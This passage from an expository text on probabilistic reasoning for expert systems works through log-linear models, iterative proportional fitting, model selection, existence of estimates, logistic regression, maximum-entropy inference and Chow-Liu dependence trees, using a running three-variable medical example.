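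In 1935 Bartlett worked out another way to get the same fit for three yes/no variables. Any table with the same pairwise marginals as the running table differs from it by a single amount t, added to four cells and subtracted from the other four. If t is added to the cell where all three variables are true, it must be subtracted from the cell where all three are false. Making the two odds ratios equal gives a cubic equation, whose solution here is t = .0073. The cell where all three are true becomes .0573, and dividing that by .20 gives .287.

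Some models need no iteration. For naive Bayes, one multiplies the marginal of e1 and c by the marginal of e2 and c, then divides by the marginal of c, so the cell with everything true is .30 × .15 / .60 = .075. According to *Direct sampling from conditional distributions by sequential maximum likelihood estimations* (2025), a log-linear model has a formula of this kind only if it is decomposable, which means roughly that it can be built from overlapping groups of variables without forming a cycle. The all-pairs model is not decomposable because its pairs form a cycle (e1 to e2 to c and back to e1).

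IPF's serious drawback for expert systems is that it works on every cell of the joint table. With twenty variables, one round rescales 1,048,576 cells for each of 190 pairs, which takes about 200 million multiplications. With sixty variables it is impossible. Jirousek (1991), in *Solution of the Marginal Problem and Decomposable Distributions*, studied IPF as a way for an expert system to combine many small tables supplied by experts, and showed that one can often store the growing joint table as a product of smaller ones. This doesn't work if the small tables include every pair of variables, because only the full set of variables contains all the pairs. For twenty variables, standard IPF therefore has to build the million-cell table to find the 210 numbers in the all-pairs model.

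### Using IPF when the findings are uncertain

Vaughan and colleagues also used the same algorithm to handle uncertain findings. Suppose that after a test, a physician assigns a probability of .70 to e1 and .80 to e2. Calculating the probability of c requires the probability of each combination of e1 and e2, but these two figures do not determine those probabilities.

Their solution was to keep the old odds ratio. They start from the e1–e2 marginal of the running table, with its odds ratio of .714, and rescale it until the probabilities are .70 and .80. The result is .549 for both findings, .151 for e1 only, .251 for e2 only and .049 for neither. Weighting the exact probabilities of c by these figures gives

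.549 × .25 + .151 × .714 + .251 × .50 + .049 × .80 = .410.

Treating the findings as independent would have given .408. The method makes little difference here because e1 and e2 are only weakly associated. It would matter more for findings that nearly always occur together.

### Choosing which terms to keep

The usual tool for deciding whether to drop a term is the likelihood-ratio test, which Wilks proposed in 1935. It compares the observed counts with those the smaller model expects:

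G² = 2 × the sum over cells of observed × log(observed / expected).

If the dropped terms are zero, G² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dropped terms. With one term dropped, G² exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. With two dropped, the 5% threshold is 5.99.

Suppose 1,000 patients fall into the cells in exactly the proportions of the running table. G² is 4.6 for the all-pairs model, which drops one term, and 24.3 for naive Bayes, which drops two. The test rejects both models, but the evidence against naive Bayes is much stronger. With 100 patients in the same proportions, the values are 0.46 and 2.4, and the test rejects neither. The dependences are just as strong, but there are too few patients to detect them.

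Adding interactions to a model never worsens its fit, so many statisticians add a penalty for size to G² and choose the model with the lowest total. For each free number, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the natural logarithm of the number of records, which is 6.9 for 1,000 patients.

| Model, 1,000 patients | Free numbers | G² | With AIC penalty | With BIC penalty |
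| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 5 | 24.3 | 34.3 | 58.9 |
| All pairs | 6 | 4.6 | 16.6 | 46.1 |
| Full table | 7 | 0 | 14.0 | 48.4 |

The full table scores best on AIC, and the all-pairs model scores best on BIC. With 100 patients, naive Bayes would score best on BIC. The terms kept therefore depend on the amount of data and the penalty the analyst chooses, as well as on the dependences themselves.

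With only a few variables, one can try every model. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses four lists of incidents to estimate how many deaths went unrecorded. Each list is a yes/no variable for whether an incident appears on it. Four variables form six pairs, and each pair may or may not interact, so there are 2⁶ = 64 models without interactions among three or more variables. The analysis fits all 64 and selects the one with the best AIC or BIC.

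Twenty variables have 190 pairs and therefore 2¹⁹⁰ possible graphs, or about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷. Testing each pair separately doesn't solve this problem, because even if no two variables were associated, tests at the 5% level would keep nine or ten of the 190 pairs by chance.

Search programs therefore move through the possible models step by step. Vinciotti and Wit's proposed program adds or removes one line of the graph at a time, guided by BIC or AIC. It sometimes accepts a change that doesn't improve on the current score but does improve on the score from several steps earlier, so that it doesn't get stuck at the first model without a better neighbour. In simulations with 13 three-valued variables, it recovered the true graph well once the sample of empty cells was about ten times the number of records.

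Papathomas (2026), in *Exploring complex dependence structures using Bayesian bi-clustering and log-linear graphical modelling*, uses clustering to guide the search for a model. The method first sorts the variables into groups and, within each group, sorts the people into clusters with similar answers. Variables in different groups are independent, and the clusters suggest which variables in the same group are directly connected. The search then proposes the more likely connections more often, along with some random ones in case the clusters are misleading. This search found good models in fewer steps than a less informed one, but the examples had no more than ten variables.

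### When the data give no estimate

A chosen model may still have no finite best-fitting values, most obviously when one of the marginals contains a zero. If no patient in the records has both e1 and c, the best fit gives that combination a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the e1–c interaction has no finite estimate.

This can happen even when the table is not very sparse. Fienberg and Rinaldo describe a painkiller trial with 193 patients in 24 cells. In one group of patients, nobody had an excellent response to either the drug or the placebo. This alone left two published models of the data without proper estimates. IPF finished in fewer than four rounds, and the only sign of a problem was that some fitted values were zero.

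A harder case has no zero in any marginal. Their smallest example, written here with the letters of the running table, has 14 patients:

| | c false | c true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 2 |
| e2 only | 1 | 3 |
| e1 only | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 4 | 0 |

Every pairwise marginal is positive, but a log-linear model also needs every cell to be positive. By Bartlett's argument, any other table with these marginals adds some amount to one of the two empty cells and subtracts it from the other, so one of them is always zero or negative. *Polyhedral conditions for the nonexistence of the MLE for hierarchical log-linear models* gives the general rule that estimates exist if and only if some table with the same marginals as the data has only positive cells.

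The same problem appears if we count how many of the three variables are true for each patient. This count, s, is always 1 or 2, so the two cells where s is 0 or 3 are empty. The expression (s − 1)(s − 2) is zero for every patient and positive for the two empty cells. When multiplied out, it has no term with more than two variables, so the all-pairs model can subtract any multiple of it from the log probabilities. A larger multiple always makes the empty cells less probable and improves the fit, so there is no best multiple.

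Software can easily miss this. Fienberg and Rinaldo ran the 14-patient table through two standard routines in the statistical program R. With its default settings, the IPF routine reported success after 12 rounds. When they asked for marginals accurate to .00001, it took 10,272 rounds. The other routine, which uses a faster method, finished in 21 rounds with no sign of a problem.

Nor is it enough to look for zeros in the marginals. Vinciotti and Wit write that estimates exist whenever the relevant marginals are positive, but the 14-patient table is a counterexample. Glonek, Darroch and Speed proved in 1988 that the rule holds only for decomposable models. Fienberg and Rinaldo (2012), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models*, count the basic patterns of zeros that rule out estimates for the all-pairs model of three variables:

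| Values per variable | Basic patterns | Patterns with a zero in a marginal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 207 | 27 |
| 4 | 113,740 | 48 |

With four values per variable, a check of the marginals would find fewer than one pattern in two thousand.

The standard errors of the missing estimates are also undefined, and the usual degrees of freedom are wrong. In the 14-patient table, the usual count gives the test of the all-pairs model one degree of freedom, but it has none, because only six cells can be estimated and the model fits them perfectly whatever their counts. Putting a tiny number in each empty cell, as the manual for the statistical package SAS advised, hides the problem. Fienberg and Rinaldo found that, in one table of three three-valued variables, the resulting test would practically never reject the model, regardless of the other counts.

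In *Computing Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Log-Linear Models*, Rinaldo (2006) developed algorithms that detect the harmful zeros, treat those cells as impossible, fit the model to the rest and correct the degrees of freedom. A penalty on large terms, like the one Vinciotti and Wit use, also gives finite values, but the data still contain no information about some of the terms, so the penalty determines their values.

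The number of records needed to avoid the problem depends heavily on which records they are. A model with only single-variable terms avoids it if each variable is true in some records and false in others. *Maximum likelihood estimation for discrete exponential families and random graphs* (2019) gives the probability of this when all combinations of values are equally likely. For twenty variables, ten records are enough 96% of the time. Real findings are often rare, so a hospital would need more.

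*Level sets and maximum likelihood estimation for the Ising model* (Skalski and Stroiński, 2025) studies the all-pairs model of yes/no variables, which physicists call the Ising model, and shows that the existence of an estimate depends heavily on which patterns appear in the records. With twenty variables, 21 different patterns can be enough: the twenty in which exactly one variable is true, and the one in which all are. Yet a database containing all 352,716 patterns with exactly 10 or 11 true variables, and no others, would give no estimate. The reason is the same as for the 14 patients, with (s − 10)(s − 11) in place of (s − 1)(s − 2). Skalski and Stroiński conjecture that fewer than 21 patterns are never enough, but there is still no simple description of all the sets of patterns that are.

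### Logistic regression: modelling only the conclusion

If the program only has to find the probability of c, most of a log-linear model is unnecessary. In the all-pairs model, divide the probability of a cell with c by that of the matching cell without c. Every term that does not involve c cancels, which leaves

log odds of c = b₀ + b₁e1 + b₂e2.

This is logistic regression, which estimates the b's directly from the cases without modeling how the findings are distributed. For 19 findings it needs 20 numbers, one for each finding and one for the starting odds.

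In the running table, the odds of c are 4.86 when neither finding is present. The finding e1 multiplies the odds by .465, and e2 multiplies them by .178. With both findings, the odds are .402 and the probability is .287, the same as in the all-pairs model. The two methods always agree when there are two findings but generally differ when there are more, because the all-pairs model also represents the findings using pairs alone, and errors in that representation can affect the terms for c.

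Naive Bayes can be written in the same form, with starting odds of 4 and multipliers of .6 and .2. It calculates each multiplier without considering the other findings, whereas logistic regression estimates them together and so allows for overlap. In the earlier example of two partly overlapping findings, the correct probability of disease was .60 but naive Bayes gave .80. For naive Bayes, the odds of disease are 16 times as high with a finding as without it. Given enough data, logistic regression would estimate this ratio as 6 and arrive at exactly .60.

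Logistic regression still assumes that each finding has the same effect whatever the others are, so it misses the exact .25 in the running table. Adding a term for e1 and e2 together would correct this but require one more number.

Logistic regression does not model how the findings depend on one another, so, like a program that stores only conditional probabilities, it can't handle a test that nobody has done. It can't predict a test's result either, so Gorry's method of choosing the next test would not work. It also has to be fitted to records that list both the diagnosis and the findings for each patient. A textbook's figures for how often each disease produces each symptom are not enough.

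It can also lack finite estimates. If every patient in the records with a certain rash had the disease, the fit keeps improving as the multiplier for the rash grows, so no finite value is best. Statisticians call this separation. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) gives one criterion for whether finite estimates exist in logistic regression and many related models, including those for rankings and for ordered answers such as "unlikely", "possible" and "likely". A single linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, checks the criterion, and the same geometry helps identify the records and terms responsible for separation. An analyst can then tell whether huge coefficients come from the data or from a failure of the algorithm.

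### Do these models avoid strong assumptions?

Vaughan and colleagues recommended log-linear models because they need few numbers and do not require "strong a priori assumptions concerning conditional independence". The all-pairs model avoids such assumptions in a narrow sense, since it does not make any two variables independent. But with twenty variables it sets 1,048,365 interactions to zero, which is a strong assumption about how the variables combine. The corresponding assumption is false in the running table.

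Unlike naive Bayes and MYCIN's rules, a log-linear model lets the analyst check its assumptions and relax them one term at a time. With 1,000 patients, the likelihood-ratio test detects the missing three-way interaction, and the analyst can put it back. Naive Bayes doesn't allow interactions between findings.

With 100 patients, though, even naive Bayes passes this test, so a model may pass without a term that is important. In a large table, one also can't test all the dropped interactions together, because many cells usually have an expected count below about 5, and the chi-square approximation then works poorly. One can still test a three-way interaction in the marginal table for its three variables, which has only eight cells. But leaving out the other variables can change the interaction or create one that is not in the full table. Vaughan and colleagues noted the same problem with pairs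 of findings, which may be associated only because the conclusion has been left out.

Vaughan and colleagues accepted that it may sometimes be necessary to assume that the higher-order dependences are absent, but thought this better than assuming no dependences at all. They also suggested that experts could supply the numbers when data were lacking. Without data, there are no observed counts to compare with the expected ones, so the absence of the dropped interactions must be taken on trust, just like the independence assumptions of naive Bayes.

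## Maximum-entropy fitting: filling in what is not known

Maximum entropy gives a reason for leaving out the missing interactions. It starts from the known probabilities. An expert or a modest set of records may provide a few, such as how often each finding occurs with a disease, but infinitely many joint tables usually agree with them. In the running table, five such numbers left the probability of c for a patient with both findings anywhere between 0 and .60. To give a single answer, a program must pick one of these tables, and the maximum-entropy rule is to pick the most uncertain one.

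### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

The entropy of a table with cell probabilities p is

H = −(sum over cells of p × log p),

where the logarithm is the natural one and an empty cell adds nothing. Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, explain −log p as the degree of surprise at an event of probability p. It is zero for a certain event and large for a rare one, and for two independent events the surprises add up. Entropy is then the average surprise. A table of eight equal cells has an entropy of log 8 = 2.079, the most that eight cells can have. The running table has 1.943, and a table with all its probability in one cell has 0.

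Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of missing information. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed using it for inference by choosing, among the distributions that satisfy the known constraints, the one with the greatest entropy. Any other distribution is less uncertain than the constraints allow, so it contains information that nobody supplied.

If we know nothing about a die, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. If we learn that one or two comes up half the time and six a tenth of the time, we can still share the probability equally within each group. One and two get .25 each, six gets .10, and the other three faces get .133 each. Equal sharing no longer works when the groups overlap. Suppose one or two comes up half the time, and two or three comes up half the time. Maximum entropy then gives .317 for two, .183 each for one and three, and .106 for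 each of the remaining faces.

### One factor for each constraint

These figures follow a pattern. Suppose constraint j fixes the probability of some event at Cⱼ, and let aᵢⱼ be 1 if cell i belongs to that event and 0 if it does not. Lagrange's method assigns a multiplier λⱼ to each constraint, and λ₀ to the requirement that the cells add up to 1. It then looks for the point at which the expression

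H − λ₀(Σᵢ pᵢ − 1) − Σⱼ λⱼ(Σᵢ aᵢⱼpᵢ − Cⱼ)

has a derivative of zero with respect to every pᵢ. That gives

−log pᵢ − 1 − λ₀ − Σⱼ λⱼaᵢⱼ = 0,

and therefore

pᵢ = constant × the product of e^(−λⱼ) over all constraints whose event includes cell i.

Each constraint contributes one factor. For the die with overlapping groups, the constant is .106 and both factors are 1.73. One and three each belong to a single group, so they get .106 × 1.73 = .183. Two belongs to both and gets .106 × 1.73 × 1.73 = .317. There is only one such maximum, because entropy is a strictly concave function of the probabilities. (If the constraints force some cells to be zero, one leaves those cells out and applies the argument to the rest.)

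An expert's conditional probability works the same way. If P(c | e1) is .545, then P(c and e1) − .545 × P(e1) = 0, which is again a weighted sum of cells with a fixed value. Only the weights aᵢⱼ change, to .455, −.545 and 0.

The log probability of each cell in the maximum-entropy table is a sum of terms, one per constraint. The table is therefore a log-linear model, and Goldman and Rivest note that it is the only one of this form that satisfies the constraints. When the constraints are marginals observed in data, the maximum-likelihood fit has the same form and the same marginals, so it must be the same table. An analyst who assumes that the other interactions are zero gets the same probabilities as one who has no information about them, and both can calculate these probabilities by iterative proportional fitting.

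It also follows that entropy measures how well a model fits. Let p be the maximum-entropy table and q any other table that satisfies the constraints. The average of log p is the same under both tables, because log p is built only from terms that the constraints fix. So

H(p) − H(q) = the sum over cells of q × log(q / p),

which is never negative. If q is the observed table from N records, 2N times this difference is the likelihood-ratio statistic G².

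### What each constraint adds

The running table shows how the answer for a patient with both findings changes as more becomes known.

| What is known | Entropy | P(c \| e1 and e2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2.079 | .50 |
| P(c), P(e1) and P(e2) | 2.034 | .60 |
| The same, plus the marginal of c and e1 | 2.027 | .545 |
| The same, plus the marginal of c and e2 | 1.956 | .324 |
| The same, plus the marginal of e1 and e2 | 1.946 | .287 |
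| The full table | 1.943 | .25 |

In the second row, all three variables are independent, so the findings have no effect on c. In the third, only e1 has an effect. The fourth row gives the naive Bayes answer, although nobody assumed conditional independence. Every cell there is the product of a factor that depends on c and e1 and a factor that depends on c and e2. Once c is fixed, the first factor depends only on e1 and the second only on e2, so e1 and e2 are conditionally independent given c.

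Dalkey (1986), in *Models vs. Inductive Inference for Dealing with Probabilistic Knowledge*, thought this was a good justification for the independence "assumption" in expert systems, even when there is no evidence for or against independence. The justification concerns what a program should believe when it has limited information, but .324 is still too high for the actual patients.

The entropies are consistent with the tests in the previous section. The entropy for naive Bayes is .01217 higher than for the full table. With 1,000 patients, 2 × 1,000 × .01217 = 24.3, which is the value of G² for naive Bayes.

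### When the constraints form a loop

Many expert systems build a joint table by multiplying small tables together. Dalkey found that such a product is guaranteed to have maximum entropy only if the overlapping groups of variables form no loop. A result attributed to P. M. Lewis, often cited at the time, had implied that the product always has maximum entropy.

The counterexample has three yes/no variables. X1 and X2 each have probability .5. X3 is certain if both are true, impossible if neither is, and has probability .5 if exactly one is. Multiplying the small tables means treating X1 and X2 as independent:

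| True variables | Product | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X1, X2, X3 | .25 | .167 |
| X1, X3 | .125 | .167 |
| X1 only | .125 | .167 |
| X2, X3 | .125 | .167 |
| X2 only | .125 | .167 |
| None | .25 | .167 |

The other two combinations are impossible. Both columns satisfy every constraint, but the even spread has the higher entropy (log 6 = 1.792, compared with 1.733 for the product), so it is the maximum-entropy table. In that table, X1 and X2 are both true with probability 1/6 instead of 1/4, which makes them dependent even though there is no evidence that they are.

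X1 and X2 aren't conditionally independent given X3 either. When X3 is true, each is true with probability 2/3. Conditional independence would require both to be true with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but in the table that probability is 1/3. Maximum entropy therefore doesn't always justify a system's assumption of independence.

Loops also rule out a simple formula for the table, as in the all-pairs model. Goldman and Rivest proposed to remove the loops by collecting more data. Suppose the known marginals are those of A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A, which form a ring. If the analyst also tabulates A, B and C together, and A, C and D together, the maximum-entropy table is

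P(A, B, C) × P(A, C, D) / P(A, C),

and no iteration is necessary. The analyst has to plan this while the raw records are still available, and the additional tables may be large.

### Why choose the most uncertain table

The entropy calculation above gives a practical argument for the rule. If a program uses the maximum-entropy table p, its average surprise at new cases is exactly H(p), whichever table satisfying the constraints is true. With any other table, the average surprise could be greater than H(p), since the true table might be p itself. For instance, a program given only the two marginals linking c to the findings has an average surprise of 1.956 if it uses the naive Bayes table, even though that table is wrong. Dalkey calls this property "guaranteed expectation".

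A second argument for maximum entropy is that tables with higher entropy can arise in more ways. There are about e^(NH) ways to assign N patients to the cells of a table with entropy H, so a small difference in entropy makes a huge difference in the number of ways. With 1,000 patients, the naive Bayes table can arise in more than 100,000 times as many ways as the running table. Grove, Halpern and Koller (1994), in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, made this precise for statements in logic. They treat every possible population that fits the known facts as equally likely and show that, as the population grows, nearly all such populations have close to the maximum entropy.

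In one of their examples, all patients with hepatitis have jaundice, 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, and 25% of patients have blue eyes. Eric is a child with jaundice. The method gives a probability of .80 that Eric has hepatitis, .25 that he has blue eyes, and .20 that he has both. It ignores that he is a child, because no fact connects childhood with hepatitis. But the link with entropy holds only for properties of individuals. If the facts include relations between people, such as who infected whom, the link seems to disappear, and Grove and colleagues suspect that maximum entropy then has no role.

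A third argument, by Shore and Johnson in 1980, derives the rule from four axioms for revising probabilities. Hunter, in *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference*, defended the rule but doubted this proof. One axiom implies that learning the probability of heads cannot change any probability conditional on the coin landing heads. Yet learning that a coin has a physical tendency to land heads two times in three makes it less likely that the coin came from the US Mint, even if it then lands heads. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had raised cases like this. Hunter thought a supporter could answer them, but he did not think the axiom was obvious enough to prove anything.

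Hunter also saw the rule as a way to change existing beliefs rather than form them from nothing. This version starts with an existing table q. Of all the tables p that satisfy the new constraints, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of p × log(p / q) over the cells. If all the cells in q are equal, this is the same as ordinary maximum entropy. Vaughan and colleagues' method for uncertain findings, which keeps the old odds ratio, also chooses the table closest to the old one by this measure.

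### Cheeseman's search for constraints

The rule produces a table only after someone has decided which constraints to include. Cheeseman (1983), in *A Method of Computing Generalized Bayesian Probability Values for Expert Systems*, gave this job to a program. Herskovits and Cooper (1990), in *Kutató*, describe the procedure, including later additions by Gevarter:

1. Find the probability of each single value in the data, and fit the maximum-entropy table to these.
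2. Compare the observed probability of each pair of values with the fitted one, and test whether the difference is significant.
3. Add the pair that deviates most to the constraints, and fit the table again.
4. When no pair deviates significantly, go on to combinations of three values, then four, and so on.

Take 1,000 patients in the proportions of the running table. As a test, one can use 2N times the fall in entropy from adding a constraint, which Herskovits and Cooper took from Jaynes for their own program. For a single constraint, values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The first round gives:

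| Combination | Patients expected | Patients observed | 2N × fall in entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c and e2 | 240 | 150 | 142 |
| c and e1 | 330 | 300 | 15.3 |
| e1 and e2 | 220 | 200 | 6.7 |

The program adds the pair c and e2 first. (With yes/no variables, one cell of a pair's table fixes the other three, since the single probabilities are already known.) The values for the other two pairs do not change, so it adds the pair c and e1 next, which gives the naive Bayes table.

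That table predicts 231 patients with both findings, up from the 220 expected at the start. Both findings are less common in patients with c, so linking each to c also makes them tend to occur together. But only 200 patients have both, and the test value for this pair has risen from 6.7 to 19.7. The program adds the pair, which gives the all-pairs model. This model predicts 57 patients with all three variables true, but the actual count is 50. The test value is 4.6, so the program adds this combination too and reproduces the full table, with its answer of .25.

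With 100 patients, every value in the first round is a tenth as large, and only c and e2 pass the test. No combination of three values is significant either. The program stops and gives a patient with both findings a probability of .375, as if e1 were irrelevant.

Gevarter (1986), at NASA's Ames Research Center, presented a program of this kind in *Automatic probabilistic knowledge acquisition from data*. Its main output was a formula for calculating any probability involving the variables in the data. Expert system builders could use it to write if-then rules with probabilities attached. These rules would all come from one joint distribution, whereas MYCIN's experts had assigned a strength to each rule separately.

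The search is "myopic", in Herskovits and Cooper's word, because it adds the best constraint at each step without considering how the choice affects later ones. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four, and the program has to fit the table again after each addition. Goldman and Rivest point out that it can avoid the space problem by storing the factors instead of the whole table. But to check a constraint, the program must still add up the cells that belong to it, and their number grows exponentially with the number of variables, although Cheeseman found a way to shorten many of these sums.

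### Inconsistent and uncertain constraints

If an expert's numbers contradict one another, no table satisfies them all, so maximum-entropy fitting has no solution. One expert, for example, put P(c) at .60 but gave other figures that implied .47. Goldman and Rivest suggest calculating all the constraints from one set of records, which avoids the problem but does not use expert judgement.

Another remedy is to let experts give ranges. Lukasiewicz (2000), in *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy*, accepts a range for each conditional probability and uses entropy to select values within those ranges. If the expert in the example widened P(c | e1) from .20 to "between .20 and .45", a joint table would fit the figures, with P(c | e1) at .436. Ranges make contradictions rarer, but someone still has to decide which numbers to widen.

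Another difficulty is that the standard method treats an observed frequency as exact, whether it comes from ten patients or ten million. Cheeseman and Stutz (2005), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, report that Jaynes knew of this problem and suggested either ignoring it or adding constraints on the variance. They reject both suggestions and instead describe the uncertain constraint by a probability distribution, then compute the maximum-entropy table for each possible value. This gives a range of plausible tables instead of one.

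Their example is a three-sided die whose average score is known only from a sample. If 50 throws average 2.2 and that average is treated as exact, maximum entropy gives .24 for a one, .32 for a two and .44 for a three. But the standard error of the average is about .11, and lowering or raising the average by that much changes the probability of a three to .38 or .50. A physician who saw only ".44" could not tell how little data it was based on.

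Cheeseman and Stutz warn that, however much data is available, the method assumes that no important constraint has been left out. Its predictions are credible only if there is good reason to believe this. In the running table, the marginals that lead to .324 are exactly right, and the answer is wrong only because the relation between e1 and e2 is missing. Experts may leave out a probability because they cannot estimate it or because nobody asked, and neither is evidence that two findings are unrelated.

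Cheeseman's search partly meets this objection because it looks for missing constraints in the data, but it cannot help when the numbers come only from experts.

### The choice of variables

The answer can also depend on which variables are used to describe the problem. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller give the example of an object about which we know nothing. If the only variable is whether the object is colourful, maximum entropy assigns a probability of 1/2 to its being colourful. If the variables are instead red, blue and green, and "colourful" means having at least one of these colours, seven of the eight combinations qualify and the probability is 7/8.

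The same effect occurs with probabilistic information. Suppose we know that half of all birds fly. With the variables "bird" and "flies", there are four possible combinations. Maximum entropy makes them equally likely, so the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. With the variables "bird" and "flying bird", only three combinations are possible, because every flying bird is a bird, and the probability becomes 2/3. The known fact is the same in both cases and has no bearing on how common birds are.

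The defence is that every useful method has this weakness to some extent. Halpern and Koller prove that a method whose answers never depend on the description, and which ignores irrelevant information, can do little more than draw logical consequences. Such a method could yield nothing of interest about red birds from the fact that at least 90% of birds fly, because the red ones could logically be the exceptions. It could not even treat two variables as independent when nothing is known about either.

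As a compromise, they suggest that the answers must stay the same only under changes of description that make sense for the subject. Replacing "colourful" with three colours could be such a change, but replacing "red" with "sparrow" would not. This puts some of the burden on whoever chooses the variables. For an expert system, the risk that answers will change with the description is greatest where information is scarcest, because an event whose probability comes from records keeps that probability under any description.

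### Causes and their effects

Dalkey's counterexample looks odder if X1 and X2 are causes and X3 is their effect. Learning how the effect depends on its causes should not change the estimate of how often the causes occur together, but with maximum entropy it does.

A version of the example became known as "Pearl's puzzle" because Judea Pearl presented it as a counterexample to maximum entropy. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, retells it and traces it to Dalkey. Three people, A, B and C, may come to a party, and at first all eight combinations of guests are equally likely. A and B decide independently. C telephones the host and stays at home if both of the others are coming. This rules out one combination, so maximum entropy gives each of the remaining seven a probability of 1/7. The probability that A comes falls from 1/2 to 3/7,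 and if A does come, the probability that B comes is only 1/3. Maximum entropy has therefore changed the probabilities for A and B because of C's rule, even though neither of them knows about it.

The source of the information helps explain the party example. If someone who had seen the guest list told us only that A, B and C were not all on it, that would be evidence about all three people, and 1/7 for each remaining combination would be correct. But a description of how C decides is evidence only about C.

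Lukasiewicz gives a related example in which the only known number is the probability u that Mr Holmes's daughter telephones when she hears the burglar alarm. Maximum entropy then gives the alarm, with or without a burglary, a probability of

1 / (1 + 2uᵘ(1 − u)¹⁻ᵘ).

If u is .5, the probability that the alarm rings is 1/2. If u is 1, meaning that the daughter always calls when the alarm rings, it falls to 1/3. Maximum entropy assigns more probability to the state that leaves more possibilities open, and a ringing alarm now leaves only one (she calls), while a silent alarm leaves two (she calls or she doesn't). Making the daughter more reliable therefore lowers the probability assigned to the alarm ringing.

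The usual reply is to maximise entropy in stages, following the causal order. One first finds the most uncertain distribution for the causes, using only the constraints on them, then holds it fixed and finds the most uncertain distribution for each effect given its causes. In the party example, each combination of A and B has probability 1/4, and C comes with probability 0 if both are coming and 1/2 otherwise. In the Holmes example, the alarm has a probability of 1/2 whatever the daughter does. In Dalkey's example, X1 and X2 stay independent, and the probability that all three are true is .25.

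Lukasiewicz developed this procedure from an idea of Hunter's and proved that it always agrees with a Bayesian network, a directed graph in which each variable has a small table of its probabilities given its direct causes. Ordinary maximum entropy is guaranteed to agree only for trees, in which no variable has more than one direct cause. Janzing justifies working in stages by assuming that one mechanism produces the cause and a separate one produces the effect from it, so information about the second mechanism gives no information about the first. This argument is still difficult to extend to every kind of causal graph.

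If-then rules create a similar conflict. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) describes two people, Anna and Kilian, who are drinking tea when the doorbell rings. Each will answer the door if the other does not. Read as logic, both rules mean that at least one of them answers. A log-linear model that gives each rule a factor of 2 therefore multiplies the weight of three outcomes by 4: Anna alone, Kilian alone, and both together. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 4/13, and the probability that nobody answers is 1/13. But if the rules describe causes, Anna and Kilian should not both answer. On the causal reading the paper proposes, when the rules always hold, exactly one of them answers, and each is equally likely to do so.

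They trace the conflict to Jon Williamson's principle that considering further, unobserved effects should not change one's beliefs about anything else. Ordinary maximum entropy can violate this principle, as it did in the example of the daughter's telephone call. Williamson's solution was again to maximise entropy along the causal order.

The order matters even when the joint table is exactly right, because the table describes what people will observe, not what will happen if they intervene. Eelink and colleagues illustrate this with a road beside a sprinkler. Half of all days are cloudy. It rains on 60% of cloudy days and never on clear ones. The sprinkler runs on 10% of cloudy days and 70% of clear ones. Rain or the sprinkler makes the road wet with probability .9, and a wet road is slippery with probability .8.

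If someone sees that the sprinkler is off, the probability of clouds rises from .50 to .75, and the road is slippery with probability .75 × .6 × .9 × .8 = .324. (Their text has .432, apparently from an error in the division.) If someone switches the sprinkler off, the probability of clouds stays at .50, and the road is slippery with probability .50 × .6 × .9 × .8 = .216. Calculating the second figure requires the information that clouds affect the sprinkler and not the reverse. The joint table alone does not contain this information, so it usually has to come from an expert or an experiment.

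## Dependence trees and Bayesian networks: choosing which dependences to keep

Maximum-entropy fitting can turn any consistent set of constraints into a joint table, but someone must first decide which dependences to include. Chow and Liu solved this problem in *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees* (1968) for models that link variables only in pairs and have no loops. Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl and others developed in the 1980s, allow dependences among larger groups of variables. They became the main reply to the argument that probability needs too many numbers.

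### Finding the best tree

In a dependence tree, each variable depends directly on at most one other. If lines join e1 to c and c to e2, for example, the probability of each cell is P(c) × P(e1 | c) × P(e2 | c), with "not" before each variable that is false in that cell. A tree of twenty yes/no variables needs 39 numbers: one for the variable at its root and two for each of the other 19. Naive Bayes needs the same total because it is a tree with the conclusion at the root.

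Twenty variables can form 20¹⁸ different trees, or about 2.6 × 10²³, far too many to try. Chow and Liu showed that a program only needs to examine the 190 pairs. They measured the strength of each pair's association by its mutual information:

I(x, y) = the sum over all values of x and y of P(x, y) × log[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))].

This is zero if x and y are independent, and it increases with how much one tells us about the other.

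To see why pairs are enough, take the logarithm of the probability that a tree gives to a cell. Each variable x contributes log P(x), and each line between x and y contributes log[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]. The tree's average surprise at new cases is therefore

the sum of the variables' separate entropies − the sum of the mutual information along the lines.

The first sum is the same for every tree, so the best tree is the one whose lines have the largest total mutual information. To build it, a program sorts the pairs of variables from highest to lowest mutual information and keeps each pair unless it would close a loop. It never needs a table of more than two variables. *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* credits Chow and Wagner's 1973 work with showing that, if the data come from a tree, the probability that the method finds that tree approaches 1 as the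 number of records grows.

In the running table, the mutual information is .0710 for c and e2, .0076 for c and e1, and .0034 for e1 and e2. The program keeps the first two pairs and rejects the third, which would close a loop. There are only three possible trees:

| Tree | Total mutual information | P(c \| e1 and e2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e1 – c – e2 | .0786 | .324 |
| c – e2 – e1 | .0744 | .375 |
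| c – e1 – e2 | .0110 | .545 |

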